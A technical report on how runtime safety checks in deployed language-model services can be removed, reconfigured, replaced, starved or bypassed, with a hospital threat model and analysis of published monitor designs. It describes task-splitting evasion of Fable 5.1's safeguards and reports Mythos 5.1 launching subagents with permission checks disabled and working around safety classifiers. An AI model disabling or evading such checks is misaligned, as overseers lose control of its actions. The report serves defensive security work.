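# Tamper resistance of runtime safety checks in deployed AI software

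## What a runtime check is and what would make it tamper-resistant

A runtime check is a test that software performs while an AI model is serving a request, and its result can block or change what happens next. Companies that offer language models as online services use these checks alongside training, which changes how the model itself responds. The checks are separate code that examines the request, the response or the numbers inside the model. A policy module is the code and settings that carry out one or more checks. The operator is whoever runs the service and controls its software and settings, and may be a different company from the model's developer.

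A policy module is ordinary software, so a person with enough access can tamper with it by removing it, altering it, replacing it or cutting off the data it needs.

Two products released on September 1, 2026 show how much can depend on such software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the AI developer's report on its tests of the models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and differ only in their safeguards. The public gets Fable 5.1, whose safeguards block risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Some of those safeguards are relaxed in Mythos 5.1, which is available to vetted people and organisations.

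With the safeguards off, the model wrote full working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser, in a test setup without the browser's sandbox. On most interfaces, a request that Fable 5.1's classifiers flag goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8. The public product is therefore separated from the restricted one by a few pieces of software and the operator's decision to run them. Training also provides some protection. Without the production safeguards or a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful single prompts in the company's standard test. Anthropic had released the predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the same way, and reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

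### The path of a request

A request first reaches a gateway, a server that identifies the customer and applies usage limits. The gateway passes the request to the serving engine, the program that loads the model and answers requests with it; vLLM is a common open-source example. The engine's host process runs on ordinary processors. It splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), groups requests into batches and launches GPU kernels, which are programs that run on the graphics processor and are unrelated to an operating-system kernel.

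The GPU kernels run the tokens through the model's layers. Each layer produces activations, arrays of numbers that the next layer takes as input, and the last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The engine picks one token according to those scores, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete. The host process then turns the tokens back into text and returns it through the gateway. If the response contains a tool call, such as an instruction to send an email or run a command, another program executes the call and sends the result back to the model.

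Text filters sit at the two ends of this path. They need only the text, so an operator can run them on a different machine from the model. An activation probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, sits in the middle. Activations exist only briefly in GPU memory, so in practice the probe runs inside the engine or very close to it. Limits on token choice apply after the model scores the tokens, when the engine rules out certain tokens before selecting one. A tool-call monitor comes last, between the model's proposed call and its execution, and is often the final point at which software can prevent an effect on the outside world.

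Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards combine two of these. A probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. A separate language model classifier then examines the escalated traffic, and its output and the probe's together determine whether the conversation is blocked. This saves the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. It also means that someone who disabled the probe would stop traffic from reaching the classifier without having to tamper with the classifier itself.

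### Three requirements from 1972

The standard account of what makes a check trustworthy comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported the findings of a panel that the US Air Force had asked how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel worried less about outsiders than about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write a program that modified the operating system and suspended its controls.

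Its answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what the user behind that program may do. Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that implement the idea:

1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. The system must invoke it always.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

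Anderson gives a reason for each requirement. A mechanism that somebody can alter provides no security. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. If the mechanism is not small enough to verify, nobody can know whether it works correctly in all cases, so there is no basis for certifying the system.

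Complete mediation, the second requirement, means that no protected operation happens unless the check has run. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold.

Anderson tested the principles on the Honeywell HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program called on the GCOS supervisor for essential functions such as input and output. Most of the supervisor ran with that confinement suspended, so the check did not always apply. The supervisor could not be relied on as the checking mechanism either, because it and its supporting software came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it. Similarly, if a debugging mode or a bulk-processing route in an AI service skips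 the policy module, the code behind that route becomes part of the trusted computing base, whether or not anyone has reviewed it.

### Monitors inside the program they guard

A monitor is easiest to protect when it runs apart from the program it watches. Erlingsson and Schneider (1999) explain in *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies* that memory-protection hardware then prevents the program from corrupting the monitor's instructions or data. However, every switch between program and monitor takes time. The monitor also gains control only at events that cause a switch, such as a call to the operating system, so it cannot enforce rules about what happens purely inside the program.

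Their alternative was to rewrite the program so that it contains the checks, which produces an inlined reference monitor. Each policy is written as a security automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. For the policy "send no messages after reading a file", the automaton starts in a state that permits everything, and a file read moves it to a second state that has no rule for sending. The rewriting tool, SASI, inserts a copy of the automaton before every machine instruction, deletes the parts that cannot matter for that instruction and compiles the rest. If the program attempts an event for which the current state has no rule, the inserted code halts it. With a basic memory-protection policy, one memory-intensive benchmark took 3.6 times as long as its unmodified version, and a program that computes message digests took about 1.4 times as long.

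An activation probe inside a serving engine is an inlined monitor in this sense. Activations pass from layer to layer without any operating system calls, so a monitor that depended on such calls would never run.

Inlining makes Anderson's first requirement harder to meet, because it removes the boundary between the program and the monitor. Erlingsson and Schneider therefore say the program must be prevented from modifying the monitor's variables, jumping around the monitor's code, and changing its own code or loading new code, since new code could undo the other two protections. Their version for Intel processors added a memory-protection policy to every program it rewrote, so that the inserted checks also protected one another. Their version for Java relied on the language's type safety and had to forbid some of its features, including loading new classes at run time.

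*A Language-Based Approach to Security* (Schneider, Morrisett and Harper) presents program analysis and rewriting as a way to keep the trusted computing base modest in size. That is plausible where a small tool processes all the code and guarantees the protections, but a probe that an engineer has added to a serving engine has no such tool. Other code in the same process can usually write to the probe's memory, so the whole process becomes part of the trusted computing base. This makes it harder to meet both the first requirement, that the check be tamperproof, and the third, that it be small enough to verify. Inlining the check does not guarantee the second requirement, that it always be invoked. *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language* (Vanoverberghe and Piessens) calls this property, complete mediation, "non-trivial" to ensure when the rewriting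 tool works on a language with modern features.

### What a monitor can stop

Even a monitor that met all three requirements could enforce only some policies. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, characterised the class of policies that a mechanism can enforce by monitoring execution. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this work to AI agents that use tools. Ray describes a gate that examines each proposed tool call before it takes effect and can allow it, block it or substitute another action.

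Suppose first that the gate has correct answers to every factual question its policy raises. Ray proves that it can then enforce exactly the safety policies that its memory can represent. A safety policy here is one where every violation happens at a definite point in the sequence of actions, so that refusing one action prevents it. For example, the gate can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient by keeping a running total per recipient per day and refusing any transfer that would exceed the cap. The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety policy, because the confirmation may still come and so there is no point at which the agent has definitely broken the rule. The gate cannot recall a payment after it is sent, and blocking the payment would also disrupt agents that would have confirmed.

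A monitor can suppress only events that the AI system controls, not users' actions or changes in the environment. Alglave and Cousot (2026) state this limit in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, in their formal account of when an AI system may rely on a message. For example, an output filter can hold back the next sentence of a response but not the one already on the user's screen. Similarly, a monitor in one data centre has no effect on a copy of the weights in another.

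A guard is also limited by what it can observe. Different situations may produce the same observation, and in Alglave and Cousot's account a sound guard accepts only if all of them would pass. If only some would pass, the guard has to refuse some legitimate requests or give up soundness and admit some illegitimate ones.

Tests of Fable 5.1 show the problem in practice. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to attack the safeguards, and the firm spent about 74 hours, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 candidate breaks. In ten of these, the testers had split a forbidden task into defensive or educational requests that the policy allows, without revealing the target or the overall aim. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim. Four of the ten sessions produced a working exploit, each time only with the help of a second, weaker model, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could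 do about as well unaided. A defender and an attacker can send the same harmless-looking request, and a check that receives only the request cannot distinguish between them.

When the policy depends on a judgement, such as whether an email contains personal data, Ray states the limit statistically. Any fixed body of information has a best achievable trade-off between missed violations and false blocks, and no combination of classifiers using only that information can beat it. Ray also points out that a rule that blocks everything can satisfy a guarantee about missed violations. A low miss rate therefore means little unless we also know how many legitimate requests the check refuses.

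### Tampering and evasion

Evasion occurs when an intact check runs on an input and wrongly allows it, whereas tampering interferes with the check itself. Better classifiers and more testing defend against evasion, while isolation and access control defend against tampering.

The model itself can tamper with runtime checks. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 launched subagents (further copies of a model working on part of a task) with their permission checks disabled. The checks never ran, so this was different from fooling a check with cleverly worded input. The same monitoring found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the company judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

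A claim that nobody can switch a check off covers only tampering, not evasion. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues that evasion will always remain possible, because for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat it. After the paper appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev works, publicised the result in June 2026 as a mathematical proof.

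The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It concerns a checker that accepts a statement only when it has a valid proof, and statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since the policy forbids infinitely many prompts, the statement is true of infinitely many of them.

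A program can search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts the statement. The number *n* appears once in this program and takes about log₂ *n* bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for large *n* the whole program is much shorter than *n*. If it ever output a prompt, it would be a short program that outputs that prompt, and the statement the checker had just accepted would be false. So the checker can never accept the statement, even when it is true. Vassilev gives a second version for models that accept only prompts up to a fixed length.

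Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that does not follow from the proof as it stands. The unprovable statements concern the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a filter does not need to know that length to block the prompt. Vassilev also defines *x* as coming from the set of prompts that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks. A filter that refuses everything is a finite rule that no prompt evades, so such a theorem would at least have to require that the filter let useful requests through.

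The practical warning has better support than the proof. Vassilev cites competition results in which prompt attacks on language-model agents almost always succeeded, and Anthropic says it does not expect its own classifiers to be perfectly robust. NIST sensibly concludes that operators should keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against them, and plan to limit the damage when one gets through. These updates make tamper resistance harder to build, because the policy module has to allow authorised changes while resisting all others.

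### The hardware terms

Isolation from the operator's own machines usually relies on three pieces of hardware-backed technology.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the host system cannot read or alter by normal means. On an ordinary server, an administrator with full privileges can inspect and rewrite the memory of any program. Confidential computing, the general name for work with TEEs, keeps data encrypted even while a program is using it, as NIST describes in a draft on protecting AI workloads. A confidential VM is a virtual machine, including its operating system, that runs entirely inside a TEE. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* lists the parts of such a system: a processor with AMD's or Intel's version of the technology, a GPU with a confidential mode, secure firmware, a host operating system, the software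 that launches the virtual machine, and the virtual machine's image. Because the isolation surrounds the virtual machine as a whole, if the serving engine and the policy module both run inside it, the TEE protects the module from the host but not from the engine.

A measurement is a hash of the code and settings loaded at launch. A hash is a short string computed from a file so that even a small change to the file almost certainly produces a different string. If the measured files include the policy module and its thresholds, removing the module changes the measurement. But the measurement does not change if the engine fetches a different threshold over the network after launch. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) therefore treats the static identity of an application's image and its running behaviour as separate layers of evidence.

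Remote attestation gives someone elsewhere a hardware-signed measurement of the running software. A customer or regulator can compare it with the measurement of a version they have examined, instead of relying on the operator's account of what is on the machine. If the attestation rests on a launch measurement alone, it identifies the software that started, and the reader still has to establish from the code that this software sends every request through the check. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* (Bursell, 2025) describes attestation as cryptographic proof that models, data and computations remain unaltered, which is too strong for attestation of this kind.

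## List who could switch the check off, and from where

In this example, a hospital runs a vendor's language model on its own GPU servers. The vendor supplies the weights, a third company writes the policy module, and a health regulator wants assurance that the module runs whenever the model does. The hospital's developers wrote an application that doctors use to summarise records and draft letters with the model. The model can also call tools that look up a patient's record or send a message.

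Suppose the policy module contains three checks. The vendor's licence requires the first, an activation probe that looks for requests about biological weapons. A text filter stops patient details from leaving the hospital in a response, and a monitor examines each message before the message tool sends it.

Here the hospital is the operator, so its staff control the machines and settings behind checks that the vendor and the regulator want to enforce on the hospital itself. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of the security of models offered as services, calls this arrangement a dedicated or private deployment and describes it as common in finance, healthcare and government. In the more familiar arrangement, the vendor runs both the model and its checks, and customers send requests over the internet.

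Like a customer of a hosted model, the regulator receives claims about what is running but cannot look inside the system. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences and found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without that provider's cooperation. A regulator, unlike a customer, can order the hospital to install such a protection, but it still depends on the hospital to do so.

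Vendors and hospitals also have interests unrelated to the check. In NVIDIA's comparison of three ways to deliver a model, a hosted service protects the vendor's intellectual property, open weights on the customer's premises protect the customer's data, and confidential computing protects both. An installation could protect both without any runtime check, so the regulator's interest needs its own analysis.

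### Five outcomes and eight actors

Tampering with the hospital's policy module can have five outcomes:

1. Removed: requests reach the model and no check runs on them.
2. Reconfigured: the check runs with settings that change its effect, such as a threshold that no request can reach.
3. Replaced: other code, or another classifier, gives the verdict in the module's place.
4. Starved: the genuine module runs, but does not get the text, activations or computing time it needs.
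5. Left behind: somebody runs the weights on another machine that does not have the module.

The fifth outcome doesn't change the hospital's own installation, so an inspection of its servers could find nothing wrong. Starving the module is also easy to miss, because it still appears in the list of running programs.

The concern here is a service that keeps answering without an effective check. Turning off the whole service does not cause this problem, since a model that is not running gives no unchecked answers. NVIDIA, for example, accepts in its *Trust & Threat Model* that whoever runs the machines can power them off.

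The table below assumes ordinary servers without a TEE.

| Actor | What it controls | Removed | Reconfigured | Replaced | Starved | Left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, such as a doctor | Prompts, uploaded files, timing of requests | No | Only if the application passes settings through | No | Only if the service skips the check under heavy load | No |
| Application developer | Request options, the address that requests go to, the tools on offer | If the engine accepts requests that have not passed through the module | If callers can set the module's options | No | If the application chooses what text the check receives | Only with access to the weight files |
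| Operator | Engine version, launch settings, module settings, network routes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Host administrator | Operating system, disks, the memory of every process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Policy author | The module's code and updates | No | Yes, by changing the defaults | Yes, through an update | Yes, through an update that reads less | No |
| Model vendor | The weights and updates to them | No | No | No | Yes, if an update changes the activations that a probe reads | Yes, since it already has the weights |
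| Model acting through its tools | Whatever its tools have permission to change | If those permissions cover the module | If they cover its settings | If they cover its files | If they cover its inputs | If they cover the weight files |
| Someone with physical access | Drives, memory, cables, power | If the disks are unencrypted | If the disks are unencrypted | If the disks are unencrypted | If the service keeps answering after losing contact with the check | If the weights are unencrypted |

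A user who can only type prompts has very few ways to tamper with the check. Hostile users mostly try to evade it instead, so a product that withstands them may never have been tested against anyone in the rows below.

The operator and the host administrator can both cause all five outcomes, but they belong in separate rows because different protections apply to them. The operator is the organisation that decides how the service runs, and it acts through settings the software is meant to obey. A host administrator may be a contractor who maintains the servers and has no authority over the model. A confidential VM can block the administrator's access to the module's memory, but the operator can still loosen the threshold if the software accepts new settings after launch.

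The vendor could disable the check by accident, so its row matters even though the vendor seems to want the check to work. The probe is fitted to the activations of one particular model. If the vendor ships new weights and nobody refits the probe, it still receives numbers of the right shape, but their meaning may have changed. If the vendor also supplied the serving engine, it would belong in more of the columns, because the engine controls whether the module is called.

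Zhou and colleagues sort attackers into six classes, which help test the table for gaps. Four have no row of their own. A side-channel observer infers other people's prompts from timing or encrypted traffic, which breaks confidentiality but does not disable a check. A content injector controls web pages, e-mails or tool responses that the model reads. This attacker could tamper with the check only by steering the model into using its tools against the check, so the model's row applies. A customisation user uploads data to fine-tune the model. A hospital department allowed to do this could alter the activations that the probe reads, so it belongs beside the vendor in the "starved" column. Supply-chain attackers control software libraries or model files before they reach the hospital. The hospital would need to extend the rows for the vendor and the policy author to cover their suppliers.

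The model itself could switch the check off if its tools run with permissions over the module. Jozu, which sells control software for AI agents, says an agent disabled enforcement running in its own environment. The account, reported in Help Net Security's *Jozu Agent Guard targets AI agents that evade controls*, is unverified.

One person can appear in several rows. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about their classes, noting that a developer may also be a fine-tuning user and control the documents that the model retrieves. In a small hospital, the people who write the application may also administer the servers, so a list of job titles would overstate the separation between roles. It is safer to list the accounts that can write to the module's files, change the engine's launch settings or read the weights, and then find out who holds each account.

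### Switches in the documentation

The hospital's developers may be able to leave out a check without special access, because the product documentation explains how. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, puts filters called rails around a model in four categories: input, dialog, retrieval and output. All four run by default, but a request can list which categories to apply, and the toolkit then skips the others.

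NVIDIA gives the example of a developer who wants to check only the user's input and so has to disable the other checks. The feature makes sense for someone who already has a separate output filter. The option is also available through the toolkit's server, so a program that calls the server can presumably set it too, unless something removes the option before the request reaches the server.

In the hospital, a developer measuring response times might ask for input rails only and forget to change the setting back. The text filter would then not examine any responses, but the module's files would be unchanged and their hash would match the expected value. Ordinary configuration like this is probably the most common way for a check to be switched off, because it takes one documented option and no intrusion. This judgement is based on how little the step requires, and counts of real incidents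 would be better evidence.

Some settings leave the check running but remove its effect. Databricks, a data and AI platform company, lets customers put a guardrail into a dry-run mode, in which the guardrail evaluates each request or response and records the result without enforcing it. This is useful for testing a new filter before it can block anyone's work. But if a regulator asked the hospital only whether the check had run on every request, the hospital could truthfully answer yes even if none of the results had been enforced.

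On a hosted service, the provider can control whether a customer may switch the check off. Microsoft, for example, must approve a customer of its Azure OpenAI service for modified filtering before that customer can turn content filters off or have them label content without blocking it. If the hospital ran its own servers with a similar setting, it could change the setting without outside approval.

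Healthcare operators can have good reasons to ask for an exception to a safety filter. *Azure OpenAI* (Müller, 2025), a post on a Microsoft support forum, describes a transcription product for doctors that its developers were extending to psychologists and psychiatrists. Dictated notes in that field naturally mention self-harm as a clinical observation. According to the post, the service kept blocking these notes even after the developers had adjusted the filters and requested an official exception. This is one user's unverified account, but the problem is plausible. A hospital with the same problem and full control of the filter would be under pressure to loosen it, and might loosen it more than the notes require.

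The hospital could fix the module's options on the server, reject requests to change them, and put someone outside the application team in charge of those options. The application developers could then no longer switch the check off, but the operator still could.

### Where the check runs

A check's location determines which of these actors can reach it, and also what information it has to work with.

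| Placement | What the check sees | Who can reach it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the serving engine's process | Activations, token scores and text | Anyone who can change the engine or run code in its process, as well as the operator and host administrator | Little delay, but no boundary between the check and the engine |
| Separate process on the same machine | Text, and activations if the engine copies them out | The operator, the host administrator and any program with rights over the process | Copying data, plus the check's own computation |
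| Operating-system kernel | System calls and the tool calls that pass through it | Anyone who can load kernel code or choose which system starts | Work inside a very privileged program, where a mistake can affect the whole machine |
| Separate machine | Text and tool calls that the network sends to it | Its own administrators, and anyone who can route traffic around it | A network round trip and additional hardware |

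Activation probes have the strongest case for running inside the engine. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan et al., 2026) runs probes and similar tools within vLLM, and the engine kept at least 96% of its normal throughput with every kind tested. Such a check can examine the computation behind a token before the user sees the token. An external filter receives only text and can assess a response only after the model has written it. Its advantage is that it does not depend on whether the model's activations represent the behaviour in question.

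Moving the check into a separate process protects its memory from faults and stray writes in the engine, but the host administrator can still reach both processes, and the engine or the application still decides whether to consult the check and on what terms. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes how to deploy the toolkit as its own service and connect it to a gateway that applies the rails to an agent's tool calls. NVIDIA also offers guardrails as a microservice, a small program that other programs call over a network. Its reference page, *nemo_microservices.types.generation_rails_options_param*, lists fields that let the caller turn input, output, dialog and retrieval rails on or off, or name the individual input rails to apply.

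When the check is a language model, most of the delay comes from running the model. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, timed Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, at 851 to 1,142 milliseconds per check on an eight-core desktop processor, depending on the numerical precision. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, called the same classifier through a hosted service and measured an average of about 421 milliseconds. The inputs differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the results suggest that the choice of hardware can matter as much as the choice of process.

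Unlike the other placements, a separate machine can have different administrators, who could be the policy author or a body that the regulator trusts. But the hospital controls the network inside its own building. If the serving engine accepts connections from anywhere except the checking machine, somebody can bypass the check by sending requests directly to the engine.

Checking a model's activations on a remote machine is awkward. The volume of data is manageable, since one layer of a mid-sized model might produce 4,096 numbers per token, or about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number. But the engine would have to hold back its text until the remote machine replied. The remote machine also couldn't independently verify that the numbers it received were the ones the model computed, so someone who controlled the engine could starve the check by sending other numbers.

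This suggests a mixed arrangement for the hospital. The probe belongs in or next to the engine. The text filter can run on a machine managed by different administrators, on the only route out of the hospital. The message monitor can run on the machine that holds the messaging system's credentials, so that only the monitor can send messages through that system. The probe, which the vendor's licence requires, is then the hardest of the three to protect from tampering by the hospital.

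### Governed MCP and the operating-system kernel

Running a check in the kernel protects it from ordinary programs, because the processor prevents them from writing to the kernel's memory. Son's Governed MCP is a detailed attempt to use that protection for tool calls. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard format for an AI agent to name a tool and supply its arguments. Son argues that a guardrail library cannot restrain an agent running in the same process, because the agent's program has the same privileges as the library.

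The prototype runs in Anima OS, an experimental operating system. Agents run there as WebAssembly, a compact program format that executes inside a sandbox, and they can affect the rest of the system only through functions that the kernel offers. When an agent calls a tool, the kernel goes through six steps:

1. It checks that the request is well formed and fits the tool's declared inputs.
2. It checks that the agent's trust tier allows the tool.
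3. It applies a rate limit.
4. It searches the arguments for known attack patterns.
5. It uses a language model to judge whether the action is dangerous.
6. It compares the call with 12 fixed principles.

In the fifth step, the kernel runs the loaded model once on a question about the proposed action. It compares the model's scores for two possible next tokens, such as "Safe" and "Dangerous", after correcting for a bias it measured at startup on seven empty prompts. This is faster than a check with Llama Guard 3 because the model doesn't write out an answer. The kernel refuses the call if the model's confidence in "Dangerous" is above 0.90. If the confidence is between 0.70 and 0.90, it allows the call and logs a warning.

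Each classification took 332 milliseconds with Llama 3 8B, 358 with Qwen2.5-7B and 556 with Mistral 7B, while the other steps and the log entry together took about 11 microseconds. Son measured the three model timings outside the kernel, with the models running in an ordinary software library on the same machine. Inside Anima OS, classifications on a different set of 260 prompts averaged about 2.6 seconds, because the prototype processes each prompt one token at a time.

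The difference matters for a busy service because a single lock makes tool calls wait for each other. The gate can handle about 2.8 calls per second at 358 milliseconds each, but only about 0.4 per second at 2.6 seconds each. If a hundred hospital staff each triggered one tool call a minute, the gate would need to handle about 1.7 per second, which it could do only at the faster speed. Son expects that moving the model to a graphics processor would help, but the prototype's gate does not yet use one.

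On 101 tool calls that Son wrote and labelled, the gate caught 30 of the 37 dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, it caught only 10 dangerous ones. Independent testers might get different results, but most of the gate's catches on these examples depended on the model's judgement. The kernel's protection is therefore of little use if somebody can tamper with the model.

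Son acknowledges that the prototype does not verify the model when the machine boots. The kernel loads the model file from local storage without checking its signature or hash, so anyone who can change that file can replace the classifier. The gate's code would be intact and every tool call would still pass through it, but a different model would produce the verdicts. Son excludes substituted models from the threat model and plans to add a file check later.

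If the inference engine is unavailable, the prototype fails closed and the kernel refuses every tool call. That covers one form of starving, but not a substituted model that promptly returns the wrong answer with high confidence. Son relies on the startup calibration and the fixed principles for that case. The ablation suggests they would be a weak backstop, since the run without the language model still had the principles and missed 27 of the 37 dangerous calls. The hospital should therefore count a classifier's weights as part of the policy module and protect them as carefully as the code.

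Some routes also bypass the gate. Son listed 59 routes from agents to the system and found that 43 go through the gate. Ten of the others only read harmless information or use no protected resource. The remaining six are system calls that reach real resources without a check, including some for network access and storage. Son has withdrawn an earlier version's claim of complete coverage of 123 routes. Complete mediation now holds for the sandbox's functions and the registered tools, and the six system calls are left for later work.

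The monitor is also too large to meet Anderson's third requirement, that a reviewer be able to examine it in full. The kernel alone has about 194,000 lines of Rust, and the guarantee also depends on the compiler that confines the sandboxed programs. Rust does prevent some classes of error that were common in Anderson's day. For defence against a sophisticated attacker, Son recommends running the gate inside hardware-backed isolation provided by a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines.

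These measures protect the gate from agents, but a hospital administrator decides which operating system starts and which model file it loads. A kernel gate would therefore give the regulator little assurance about the hospital itself.

### Whom the published designs trust

Governed MCP is one of five recent designs that make very different assumptions about who might interfere:

- Zhang and colleagues assume a hostile user, and trust the operator, the serving engine and the installed policy.
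- Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *gpu_ext*, a system for loading small policy programs into GPU drivers and GPU kernels, trust the administrators who load the programs and guard against mistakes in the code.
- Son treats the agent as the attacker, and trusts the operating-system kernel, the hardware and the loaded model.
- Jin and colleagues assume that a developer may skip or misconfigure an advertised guardrail, and trust Amazon's cloud platform to measure the code correctly.
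- Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, distrust the server's operating system and hypervisor, trust Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware, and exclude attacks that need physical access.

The meaning of "tamper-proof" and similar terms changes with these assumptions. Son calls the gate "tamper-proof" because a sandboxed agent cannot address its memory. Duddu and colleagues promise regulators "tamper-resistant evidence", meaning the signed record of what an AI system did. A record can be very hard to forge even if the check it describes was easy to change. Zhang and colleagues base their design on a Linux kernel security framework, but they state that their design does not inherit the kernel's tamper resistance.

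A hospital administrator could disable the text filter by raising its threshold until nothing triggers it. Zhang and colleagues' framework would apply the new threshold, since they trust the operator to configure the service. The gpu_ext system would likewise accept a useless policy from an administrator if the policy's code passed safety verification. Son's gate would prevent agents, but not the administrator, from changing the setting.

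Under Jin and colleagues' system, the administrator could still change the threshold, but this would change the measurement, which covers the guardrail's configuration. KNOX runs its monitor inside a TEE, which should prevent the administrator from altering it while it runs. Changing the measured code before launch would also change the measurement. With either system, the regulator would discover the change only if it asked for the evidence and knew which measurement to expect.

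## Make sure the check runs on every request

A check can fail to run even when nobody has tampered with it. Serving engines get much of their speed by processing many requests together, replaying recorded computations and reusing results from earlier prompts. These shortcuts can skip a check that runs inside the engine. In the hospital, this mainly affects the activation probe, and the service would keep answering as usual if the probe were skipped.

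### How a fast engine skips a check

Engines such as vLLM process many requests together, because answering them one at a time would leave much of the GPU idle. In this method, called continuous batching, each forward pass (a run through all the model's layers) advances every active request, and the engine admits a new request as soon as a finished one frees capacity. Each pass produces one array whose rows belong to different requests. vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors*, a guide to writing code that adjusts token scores, warns that a row does not identify a request and that the engine reorders the rows at every step. The engine also reuses the slots where this code stores data about each request. The code gets no signal when a request leaves, so it has to overwrite the whole slot when the next one arrives.

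Suppose a probe keeps a running score for row 5, where a user is asking for something dangerous. If that request moves to row 3, its score stays in row 5 and is applied to the next request there. The system may then answer the dangerous request and refuse a doctor's request for a discharge letter.

An engine that replays recorded computations can skip a check completely. Launching each GPU kernel separately from Python takes time, so engines use CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that the GPU can replay without Python. A typical vLLM deployment records these graphs at startup. According to *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025), it then replays them for each request and "the actual code is no longer executed".

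Researchers often attach a probe with a forward hook, a Python function that the PyTorch library calls whenever a particular layer runs. Replaying a CUDA graph doesn't run the layers' Python code, so PyTorch never calls the hook. NVIDIA's *Numerical Errors*, a guide to faults that CUDA graphs cause without any error message, demonstrates this with a model of three layers inside a container. Each layer has a hook and so does the container, but only the container's hook runs.

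The guide also describes faults that would leave a check running but make it wrong. Recording fixes any ordinary Python number that the code passes to a GPU kernel, so if a probe's threshold were such a number, changing it later would have no effect on the replays. An "if" statement keeps following the branch it took during recording. Another fault is that some operations run during recording but are missing from every replay, because the code launched them on a different queue of GPU work. If a check were among them, a test that looked only at the recording run would pass, but the check would be absent in production.

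vLLM uses CUDA graphs by default when its usual compilation method is available. As vLLM's *CUDA Graphs* explains, the engine chooses a recording for each batch according to the batch's size and make-up, and falls back to ordinary execution, called eager mode, if no recording fits. A hook could therefore run at some moments and not at others, depending on how busy the service is. The same page recommends turning the graphs off for debugging, which is also the setting in which a developer would see the hook work. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), a plug-in for reading and changing a model's internals, still offers forward hooks but runs them only in eager mode. By default it builds its capture operations into the graphs instead.

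Cached prompts cause a different problem. If many requests begin with the same text, such as the hospital application's instructions, the engine stores intermediate results for that text and reuses them. The model does not recompute its activations for those tokens, so a probe has no activations to read there. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a system for verifying the computation behind a hosted model's answers, needs the same activations and keeps its own cache to reconstruct them.

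Engines also split long prompts across several steps. A probe that averages over a whole patient record would receive the record in pieces, mixed with other users' requests, and would have to reassemble it correctly.

vLLM has a built-in way to save activations, but vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* describes it as useful for training other models and for offline analysis. Zhang and colleagues note that plug-ins such as vLLM Hook do match each activation to its request, but leave the operator to decide whether the response waits for the analysis. If it doesn't wait, the probe can raise an alarm about a dangerous answer but cannot stop it.

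### Language Model Security Modules

Zhang and colleagues built a framework, Language Model Security Modules (LMSM), to deal with these problems once for every kind of probe. LMSM must keep evidence with the request that produced it, ensure that the evaluations required by the policy take place, and hold back text until the evaluations that cover it have finished. An engine optimisation could break any of these requirements, so LMSM checks each request for complete mediation instead of assuming it.

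The operator first installs one or more backends, which turn activations into named numbers such as a probe's score. A backend can also use a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, two tools that rewrite an activation as a combination of features, many of which respond to a single concept. The policy then specifies which numbers it uses, when to evaluate them and what to do if they cross a threshold. Its rules can refuse or end a request but cannot grant permission or cancel another rule, so adding a rule can only make the policy stricter.

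Because the policy lists everything it needs, LMSM can detect when something is missing. Before the service accepts requests, a startup check confirms that LMSM captures each declared activation at the right place in the model and with the right size, that each capture ran while the engine was starting, and that LMSM supports the engine's settings. If any condition fails, LMSM does not start and reports which condition failed.

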